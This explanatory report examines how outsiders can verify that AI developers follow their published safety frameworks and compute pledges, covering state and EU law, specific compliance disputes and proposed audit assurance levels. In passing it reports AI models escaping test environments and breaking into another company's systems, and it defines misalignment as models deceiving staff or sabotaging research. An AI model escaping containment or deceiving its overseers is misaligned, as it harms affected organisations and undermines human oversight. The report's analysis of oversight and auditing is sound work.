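# Verifying that AI developers follow their published deployment and compute policies

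## What have AI developers promised about deployment and compute, and who checks?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies that typically state which dangers they will test for, what protections they will add before customers get access to a model, and who inside the company approves that access. A few companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in 2023. California and the European Union have since legally required the largest developers to do so, and a similar requirement in New York takes effect on 1 January 2027. These rules differ considerably in whether they give anyone outside the company a way to check that it followed its policy.

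A *pledge* here is anything a developer has publicly said it will do. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which tests, safeguards or delays. An *auditor* is any outside party that checks a developer's claims using non-public information, whatever its formal title.

Developers make a model in a *training run*, in which thousands of specialized chips work for weeks or months to adjust the model's numerical parameters, or weights. *Compute* is the computing power this takes, measured in chip-hours or arithmetic operations. *Deployment* means giving people outside the company access to the model. In *internal deployment*, the company's own staff or automated systems use the model for real work, often before any customer can. A *log* is a record that software writes automatically as events occur, showing, for example, which job ran on which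 chips, or which employee sent a request to which model and when.

The distinction between internal and external deployment has legal consequences. Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a developer deploys a model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy it, or combine it with other software (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Giving the model to an outside firm mainly for testing does not count, and neither does use by the developer's own staff. A company could therefore run a model internally for months without triggering any duty that applies to deployment.

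### What developers pledge

The most common pledge is to test a model before releasing it. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks, set thresholds for severe risk and assess their models against those thresholds.

Most frameworks tie safeguards to those thresholds. For example, if tests indicate that a model could give a novice substantial help toward a biological weapon, the developer promises to strengthen its protections against misuse and theft before going further. Some pledges also restrict internal use, because a model that can evade oversight may do damage even if no customer uses it.

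Pledges about compute are rarer. In the best-known one, OpenAI said in July 2023 that over the next four years it would use 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date for research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.

Finally, the Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. By autumn 2026 the discussion had moved toward "pacing", a deliberate slowing of development. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that many of the developers at a September meeting with President Trump had joined calls for it. An auditor cannot check whether a company is following a general call to slow down until that company commits to a date or a number.

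These pledges require different kinds of evidence. A developer that promised to test before release can produce a dated test result, and anyone can compare that date with the public release. No single record can prove that a developer kept a promise not to use a model internally, or not to start a training run above a certain size. The auditor would need grounds for thinking that the records shown include all the relevant ones. Completeness also matters for pledges to devote a share of compute to some purpose, since the company may find it easier to document the compute used for that purpose than its total compute.

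### Compliance and adequacy

A *compliance review* is a check of whether a developer followed its own policy. An *adequacy review* asks whether the policy is good enough.

A compliance review checks only whether a developer kept its pledge. Suppose one developer pledges to spend an afternoon testing for biological-weapons risks before each release, and does so. It passes, even if every expert in the field considers the tests worthless. If a second developer pledges six weeks of tests and stops after four, it fails, although it did far more safety work than the first.

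When a rule makes companies follow their own policies but sets no minimum for what goes into them, each precise pledge adds a way to break the law. Cautious company lawyers therefore have reason to prefer vague or modest pledges. Compliance reviews are still worth having, because without them nobody can tell whether a company follows a demanding policy or ignores it. Reviewing a policy's adequacy is wasted effort if the policy does not describe what the company does.

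### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The statute applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. That count includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The statute places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

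Whether the law covers a company thus depends on a compute figure that the company holds. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that the law covers five to eight companies, but also said that no existing model reached the threshold. These statements are hard to reconcile, and outsiders cannot easily check them because developers seldom publish their compute figures. The legislature seems to have anticipated this problem, since it told the state's Department of Technology, which must recommend updates to the definitions each year, to consider whether parties other than the developer can verify who is covered.

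A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. Breaking a pledge in the framework therefore violates state law. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. The developer may change its framework, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

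Before or when it deploys a new model, the developer must also publish a report summarizing its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to fulfill the framework. It may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance, unless the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on severity, and only the state Attorney General can sue.

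What the state gets to see is limited:

- The Office of Emergency Services receives reports of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery.
- The same office receives summaries of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. The developer writes these summaries, and they are exempt from the state's public records law.
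- Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents can report suspected violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate against them.

Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years. The statute has no comparable rule for the underlying test records or chip logs, which a compliance review would mostly rely on.

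The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) reports that the predecessor bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to retain a third-party auditor to assess their compliance. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. An earlier version of SB 53 also included independent audits, starting in 2030, but legislators removed them to meet opponents' concerns. In the same round of narrowing, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and moved the assessments of internal use from public disclosure to confidential filing. Nearly all of these changes reduce what outsiders can learn about compliance or the consequences if they discover a violation.

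The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) accepted that SB 53 holds companies to their own pledges. Its leading objection to using the statute as a model for federal law was that there is "no systematic way to verify compliance". ARI said enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions, and would probably reach only fairly egregious cases. It separately objected that SB 53 does not prevent a company from publishing a framework that amounts to doing almost nothing, or from dropping a pledge by publishing a new version.

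There is a serious case for the light design. In his veto message on SB 1047, which the Assembly committee reproduced, Newsom warned that strict rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security and hold back useful innovation. He argued that regulation should rest on empirical evidence about what AI systems can do. Brookings similarly defended SB 53 as a way to collect the information later rules will need without freezing a technology that is still changing. It also pointed out that much of the law codifies what major companies already claimed to do, which keeps the added burden small and brings less careful firms up to the same level.

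This is a good argument for beginning with disclosure but a weaker one for leaving the disclosures unchecked, because evidence that companies select and summarize themselves is a poor basis for the later rules. The expert group that Newsom convened after his veto, whose recommendations SB 53 partly implements, agreed. In a passage of its report that ARI quotes, the group described how tobacco companies distorted public understanding of their own research, and concluded that industry claims need independent verification.

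### New York and the European Union

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*. New York's law is now similar. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher. ARI praised it for requiring reasonable safety protocols and barring the release of models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, and Brookings reported penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Both descriptions are now outdated. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments replaced much of the text with duties modeled on California's. Large developers must publish a framework and follow it, and the maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million.

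New York kept two provisions relevant to checking compliance. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The amended act also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The office can make rules, and its effectiveness will depend largely on what they require. With its own permanent staff, it could learn how each company works, which an Attorney General who acts on tips is unlikely to do.

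The European Union goes furthest. Its AI Act places duties on all providers of general-purpose models and adds more for models that pose "systemic risk". By default, that category includes models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in July 2025 to give companies a recognized way to show they meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the Code first opened for signature, but companies that don't sign must still meet the duties and demonstrate compliance by other means.

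Signatories to the Code's safety and security chapter write a framework, give it to the Commission's AI Office, and submit a report on each covered model before placing the model on the European market. They also periodically assess their own frameworks, considering separately whether the framework is adequate and whether the company adhered to it. The Code also provides for independent outside evaluators in many cases, but they evaluate the model and its risks, which they can do properly without learning whether the company followed its own release procedure.

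The Commission backs the Code with powers that neither American state has matched. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, seek access to the model through technical interfaces or source code, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can investigate when it sees a reason to, but this does not amount to a regular audit of every developer.

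### The White House accord

The United States has no equivalent federal statute. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described the accord as formalizing industry self-regulation in response to a run of alarming safety failures. Several of the signatories had recently disclosed that their models reached external systems during testing.

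*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment. An internal team should confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls. An independent board committee should receive reports from those responsible for the other three layers and ensure that the company fixes the problems they find.

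The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Duball found no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding", and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "a start".

The accord also lacked dates until 3 December 2026, when the administration's AI task force met the signatories. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by 31 January 2027. In the White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January to review its compliance with the accord, which is a softer commitment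 than the others. There are no penalties for missing a date, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Oddly, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has settled the standards the auditor will apply. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the third layer, under which the auditor assesses "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This resembles a compliance review because it uses the developer's own intention as the standard, but it covers only controls. A developer could release a model in breach of its safety framework while every monitor worked as designed. Pledges to reserve compute for safety research or to pause a training run fall outside all four layers.

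The signatories also did not settle who may carry out the assessments. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define auditors' qualifications, their independence, or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could both honor it with assessments of very different rigor. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out the major risks. The gap is real, although Desai's company sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter entry requirements for auditors.

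The accord does not specify what access auditors will have. Each developer and its auditor will have to agree by contract which logs the auditor may read, whether the auditor may question staff or examine models in internal use, and who selects the records. The findings go to the board committee, and the companies have not promised to publish them.

An auditor needs to know how much of a company's records they must see for a favorable opinion to mean anything. If the company chooses which records to show, the auditor must also work out what that selection proves, even if every record in it is true. Most of the evidence will be logs written by the company's own machines, and the auditor will have to decide whether to trust those logs.

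## What must a policy say before anyone can check it?

An auditor can check a pledge only if some possible record would show that the developer had broken it. Many published pledges are too vague for that. When critics accused OpenAI and xAI of breaking their safety frameworks in 2025 and 2026, they and the companies largely agreed on what had happened but disagreed about what the frameworks required. Neither company had named an outsider to settle the question.

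### What different pledges need as proof

The logical form of a pledge determines how much an auditor has to see.

| Pledge | What proves the company kept it | What proves the company broke it |
|---|---|---|
| "We ran test X before releasing this model." | One dated test record for that model | Complete test records that contain no such test |
| "Every model we released passed our safety review." | A complete list of releases, with a passed review for each | One release without a passed review |
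| "We did no training run above size Y." | Complete records of training compute | One larger run |
| "A fifth of our compute goes to safety." | Compute spent on safety, total compute, and the period for both | The same figures, showing a smaller share |
| "If a model reaches capability Z, we will add safeguard W before using it." | Evidence that the model is below Z, or a dated record that W was in place | Evidence that the model reached Z and the company used it without W |

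An employee can therefore expose a forbidden training run with one document, but if they never saw a promised test, another team may still have run it.

A list of releases is easier to establish than a list of training runs, because customers can see the products. But a developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so the public list may be incomplete.

Most safety frameworks consist largely of pledges to add a safeguard if a model reaches a certain capability. A developer can comply either by adding the safeguard or by concluding that the model has not reached the capability. An auditor who looks only at safeguards will miss a breach that starts with a lenient capability assessment.

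### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

A pledge to spend a share of something must specify a numerator, a denominator and a time period. OpenAI's July 2023 pledge of compute for research on controlling superintelligent AI was ambiguous about all three.

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) contains two versions of its compute pledge. In the opening paragraph, OpenAI announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and said it was dedicating 20 percent of the compute it had secured to date "to this effort". Later, it dedicated the same share "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and added that it expected many teams to contribute. The first version reads most naturally as a budget for the new team, while the second covers any work on the problem, whoever does it.

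The words "secured to date" fixed the denominator at the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, but people soon dropped them. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023) quotes Leike's remark that "20% of compute is not a small amount". A reader could easily have expected a fifth of all the compute OpenAI would ever use.

In May 2024, days after both leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the company had never delivered that share. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it received far less than 20 percent in the company's quarterly compute budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. OpenAI did not respond to his requests for comment.

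One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had ever given the team a clear method of calculating the 20 percent. The team did not know whether it meant 20 percent each year for four years, 5 percent a year, or a very small share at first with most of the compute arriving in the fourth year. To see how much this matters, suppose that OpenAI had secured one billion chip-hours by July 2023:

- At 20 percent each year, the pledge would be worth 200 million chip-hours a year and 800 million in total.
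- At 5 percent each year, it would be worth 50 million a year and 200 million in total.
- If OpenAI left most of it to the end, it could provide 10 million in each of the first three years and 170 million in the fourth. The total would again be 200 million, and nobody could establish a breach before July 2027.

The fixed denominator matters as much as the schedule. If the company used 20 billion chip-hours over those four years, 200 million would be 1 percent of the total.

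Kahn's sources agreed that the team never got close to 20 percent of the July 2023 compute. This breaks the pledge if it meant 20 percent a year for the team, but it does not clearly break the 5 percent version, because less than a year had passed. The refused requests are better evidence that OpenAI was not treating the pledge as a claim on its budget, at least for this team.

OpenAI's later statements broadened what could count toward its pledge. In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, five senators asked the company what percentage of its computing resources went to AI safety research if it did not plan to honor the pledge. OpenAI replied that it was upholding its promise to allocate 20 percent to "safety-related research over multiple years", in the words of BNN Bloomberg (2024). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post reproduced by NDTV that the pledge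 covered "safety efforts across the entire company". But the 2023 announcement had described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT, such as preventing misuse and bias. Under the 2024 wording, OpenAI could count that existing work toward the 20 percent.

The quarterly budgets and the decisions on extra requests would have settled most of this if OpenAI had also written down its July 2023 total and a list of the projects that counted. Measuring the compute is a separate problem. Outsiders instead learned of the shortfall from anonymous sources who feared losing their jobs or shares. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements let it take back the vested equity of former employees who criticized it. Altman said the company had never used the clause and was removing it.

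### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three fields. It requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at the High level in cybersecurity. Misalignment here means the model itself works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

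On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as having High capability in cybersecurity. The company was not certain the model had reached that level, but could not rule it out after the model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, acknowledges that the company was monitoring internal use only after the fact, and that such monitoring would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which OpenAI explains why its protections are sufficient.

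In the same section, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework and therefore California's SB 53. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The state Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

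The framework's wording partly supports OpenAI. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the cybersecurity table, but in the column that describes the risk. The column that lists the required safeguards has no such condition. The wording had left at least one careful reader slightly unsure before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis from April 2025, concluded that High cyber capability "probably" triggers the misalignment safeguards.

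Another passage supports the critics more clearly. The framework lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI may make to show a model is safe from misalignment. Such claims belong in a Safeguards Report, where the company must support them with evidence and its internal Safety Advisory Group must assess them. Low autonomy would then be an argument to make in the report, so it is hard to see why it should also excuse the company from writing one.

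Outsiders learned of the problem because OpenAI disclosed it. The company has promised to document the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, so a relevant record should exist. If the group wrote before the release that the rule applied only to autonomous models, that would show OpenAI did not devise its interpretation afterward, but not that the interpretation was correct. No test record could settle whether the model had long-range autonomy, because OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for that ability and relied on substitutes.

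The argument resumed in July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that the models had apparently operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, asked where the safeguards were now that the autonomy condition appeared to be met.

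Critics also asked whether the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston thought a plain reading of this definition covered the incident, but conceded that it was unclear whether the flaws were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about the Critical level.

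Soon afterward OpenAI had to apply the halting rule to an upcoming model called Astra. On 7 August it determined that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) then reported a two-week pause in one kind of training on the company's latest models. At that point the largest planned run was still on hold, but some Astra training was continuing under stricter security. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation in *Path to Astra*.

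To check the halting rule, an auditor would need the date of the designation, the date OpenAI specified its Critical safeguards, and the training logs between those dates. The auditor would also have to decide whether "may be Critical" starts the halt and whether the new security rules count as a specified standard, because the framework leaves both questions open. It also sets no minimum length for the halt, so OpenAI could comply by halting for a day if it had a standard ready to publish.

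### Disputes about which models a rule covers

Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". This wording comes from Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's side of the case. On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6 percent on an abstract reasoning test, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

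When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google's further safety evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the Deep Think release, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

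The inference is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Letting a model reason for longer can raise its scores even if the underlying model hasn't changed. Gallagher also compares the update with the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, though the previous version of Deep Think would be a fairer baseline. However, Google's pledge concerned performance, so if the increase were large enough, it would not be a complete answer to say that the underlying model is the same.

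Two records would settle the matter: the identifier of the exact model that served Deep Think users on 12 February and a dated evaluation of that model. If Google did run the further evaluations before launch, it may have kept the pledge as Gallagher quotes it, because that wording requires evaluations but does not mention publishing them.

The xAI dispute involved a much clearer rule. By Gallagher's account, the company's August 2025 framework barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent on MASK. The company replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that coding models often act on their own, which may increase the risk that they escape control.

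Outsiders could find the problem by comparing two public numbers. Whether xAI had broken its rule depended on which models the rule covered. The company had a defense if the framework exempted coding models, or if someone at xAI with the authority to do so had approved an exemption before the release. If it decided on the exemption after seeing the score, it broke the rule. An exact threshold is of little use when the company can choose afterward which models it applies to.

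### Policies rewritten to be easier to pass

Anthropic avoided a dispute about compliance by changing its commitments. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a set of if-then pledges, the company would pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. According to Gallagher, just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. That document defined risk levels but attached no binding safeguards to them. In February 2026 the company released version 3.0 of the RSP, which dropped the pledge to pause.

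Anthropic's staff explained the change publicly. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable findings as a result. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, said the company could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

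The facts were public, and anyone could compare the documents. It is still unclear whether the pressure Karnofsky described affected earlier decisions. The best evidence would be drafts of the capability assessments from that period and any dissenting comments by staff.

OpenAI now also has two documents. Its Preparedness Framework remains in force, but OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53. The newer document's highest cyber risk tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word, but the tier table omits the instruction to halt development.

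A company may reasonably keep its voluntary policy separate from its legal one so that it doesn't risk a fine each time it falls short of a demanding commitment. If a single document had to serve both purposes, the company might drop those commitments. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, including for practices that go beyond the law. But Anthropic loosened its voluntary policy within about two months of separating it from the legal one, so separation gives demanding commitments limited protection.

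An auditor can't answer "did the company follow its policy?" until someone specifies the document and the version. Gallagher points out that a reviewer who checked Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it had complied, because the framework is easy to satisfy. An auditor can at least apply the version that was in force when the company acted, and report which pledges the company has since dropped.

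Clauses that let a company relax its own rules can also be checked if they set conditions. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI for reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The full clause requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm the rival's release, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and remain more protective than the rival. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards on these grounds without a public acknowledgment, it would breach the policy.

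### Turning a policy into testable statements

Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, consider how a reviewer could make a policy measurable. The easiest option is to grade each clause as written, but this leaves vague clauses open to interpretation. They propose two better approaches.

A *control framework* breaks each pledge into objectives and then into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that reduce a risk. The company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls and puts them into practice before the review. The reviewer tests a random set of controls for each objective and reports any deviations. In the paper's example, the objective is to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) accurate after the model's release. The controls, which are each marked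 yes or no, include naming two people to monitor the safety case, reviewing threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release.

A *process maturity framework* grades how well a company carries out an activity, on a scale from 1 to 5. Homewood and colleagues apply it to a pledge to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. At level 1, the company makes few or no forecasts. At level 3, often the target, it follows a fully documented process and uses the forecasts in management decisions. At level 5, its forecasts are consistently excellent and the reviewer can recalculate their accuracy. This method suits ongoing work that is hard to judge with a yes or no. It doesn't suit bans well, because a company with mature procedures can still do a forbidden training run.

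Homewood and colleagues suggest three packages of options for companies, from minimalist to comprehensive. The two stronger ones use controls, and none uses maturity levels.

The disputed OpenAI rule shows what such a translation involves. The original requires safeguards "meeting High standard against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment. A testable version might read as follows, with invented numbers:

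1. The rule covers every model that the Safety Advisory Group treats as High in cybersecurity, including as a precaution. Low autonomy does not exempt a model.
2. Internal deployment is large-scale once more than 100 employees can use the model.
3. Before that point, the advisory group approves a Safeguards Report for that exact version of the model.
4. Monitoring software checks any action that could alter a company system before the action takes effect.
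5. An exception requires a named approver and a written reason, and the company publishes it within 30 days.

An auditor could check these statements against the group's decisions, the list of people with access, the approved report, the monitoring logs and the register of exceptions. Assuming that more than 100 employees were using GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have failed to meet the fourth statement, because it monitored their use after the fact. OpenAI could instead have written its intended meaning into the first statement. It would then have had to name a test of autonomy, set a passing score and say what happens when no reliable test exists. That would have exposed the gap in its testing before the release.

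Some policy clauses are impossible to violate. Homewood and colleagues cite Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which Anthropic complies with whether or not it consults anyone. They recommend that policies specify when consultation is required.

### Box-ticking and rules that go out of date

Precise rules can lead a company to satisfy the checklist without serving its purpose. In the safety-case example, a company could get a yes on every control even if the safety case itself was wrong. Numerical thresholds also give companies an incentive to aim just inside them. Gallagher notes that a later xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent on MASK, just under the limit. This may be a coincidence, but it is the kind of result that incentive would produce.

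Homewood and colleagues warn that vague rules can also lead to box-ticking, because a pledge may cover such a wide range of behavior that a reviewer can tick the box whatever the company does. A better safeguard is for the reviewer to report whether the company carried out each control and, separately, whether the controls achieved the company's stated objective. Publishing the controls would also help, since the company usually writes them and could choose easy ones.

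Karnofsky's account suggests that if a finding of dangerous capability automatically triggers an expensive pause, staff are under pressure not to make the finding. Making the consequence more precise increases that pressure. The policy therefore has to be just as precise about the trigger, including who decides, which tests count and what happens when the results are unclear. OpenAI, for example, handles unclear results by treating a model as High when it cannot rule the capability out.

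Precise rules can also become outdated. Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball defends SB 53's light requirements for this reason, much as Brookings did. Homewood and colleagues accept that rigid controls could make it harder for a company to respond to new risks, and that the company may have to revise them between reviews. OpenAI, for example, had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced training runs before the Hugging Face incident. A rule that named only those activities would have left other uses of its models unmonitored, and by August 2026 the company said it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework.

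OpenAI responded to the new risk by writing more exact rules. For models at or above a stated level of capability, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involve tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An auditor could check this rule by comparing the time of each such alert with the time staff dismissed it or paused the activity. If 30 minutes turns out to be the wrong limit, OpenAI can publish a new limit with a date, and the auditor can judge responses to earlier alerts by the old one.

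## How much access does an auditor need?

How much access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. For OpenAI's 30-minute rule for alerts, an auditor who gets a list of alerts from the company can confirm that staff dealt with those alerts in time. To conclude that staff dealt with every alert in time, the auditor needs access to the monitoring system. If the company may have switched the monitor off for some models, the auditor also needs an independent way to find out which models were running.

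*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that tie what an auditor can conclude to how much access the auditor has. A level describes how much confidence an audit can support rather than grading the company, so an auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. Several contributors work for organizations that assess AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They would gain from more auditing, but they also know from experience what companies let outsiders see.

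### Four levels of assurance

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor sees | Feasible when (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; an overview of its safeguards; written statements from the company; interviews with key staff | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more; $1 million or more | Partial access to the inner workings of key systems; samples of training and testing logs; compute allocation records; safety cases; release decisions; past incidents; staff from several departments | Early to mid-2026 |
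| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The inner workings of every model; detailed logs and compute accounts; internal messages about safety; any decision or relevant employee | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips themselves and unannounced inspections | Possibly late 2027 |

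The costs are loose guesses, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, and the last two dates assume that significant investment begins soon.

To see what the levels mean for compliance, suppose a developer pledges not to let its staff use a new model until a safety committee has approved it.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on *representations*, which are formal statements by company staff that something is true. The auditor can read the policy, ask to see the committee's approval of one model, and interview a few people about how the committee works, and will notice if the approval does not exist. The auditor can also find basic failures in the model's safeguards and dangerous capabilities that show up in standard tests. The paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. But the auditor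 cannot tell whether the company's documents match what its staff do, and will not discover a model that nobody mentions. In some other industries, a check this limited would not count as an audit.

AAL-2 is the first level at which an auditor can do a real compliance review. The auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence. They can compare the date of the committee's approval with a sample of logs showing when employees used the model. They repeat some of the company's tests to see whether it ran them as described, and use statistical signatures to check that the model they examined is the one the company deployed. These checks can expose negligence, cherry-picked test results and departures from policy in the areas the auditor examines. In the paper's example, the auditor has reproduced the company's capability tests and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

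However, an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the areas they sample are representative and that the company is not actively deceiving them. If the company gave staff an unapproved model and left it off the list of models, the auditor would have no reason to ask for that model's logs, even if they sampled more models from the list.

At AAL-3, the auditor no longer assumes that the company is honest. Every company activity is in scope by default, and the auditor decides where to look and observes major decisions as the company makes them. The auditor also gets a figure for the company's total compute to compare with its list of models. An unlisted model still uses compute, so if the known projects account for only part of the total, the auditor can ask what the rest was used for. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor using compute accounting to confirm that there were no undisclosed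 training runs above an agreed size. They warn that this accounting is technically difficult, and that auditors at lower levels will probably have to take claims about compute on trust.

AAL-3 also changes who pays for and oversees the audit. Someone other than the audited company has to pay, and an oversight body receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself. The auditor still assumes that the monitoring works and that at least one of the auditors is honest and competent. A company that secretly altered the monitoring software could escape detection, as could several parties acting together. According to the paper, someone who expected the company to exploit every opportunity to cheat would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

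AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that the United States and China might need it to check an agreement on AI safety. Several independently selected teams audit the company, inspect its facilities at short notice and destroy sample chips to look for tampering. They also use signed statements from chips about the software they are running, and logs that reveal later deletions. This could catch a company that used an unapproved model on a small number of chips and falsified its records. Evasion methods that no expert has thought of, or undiscovered flaws in well-studied cryptography, could still defeat the audit.

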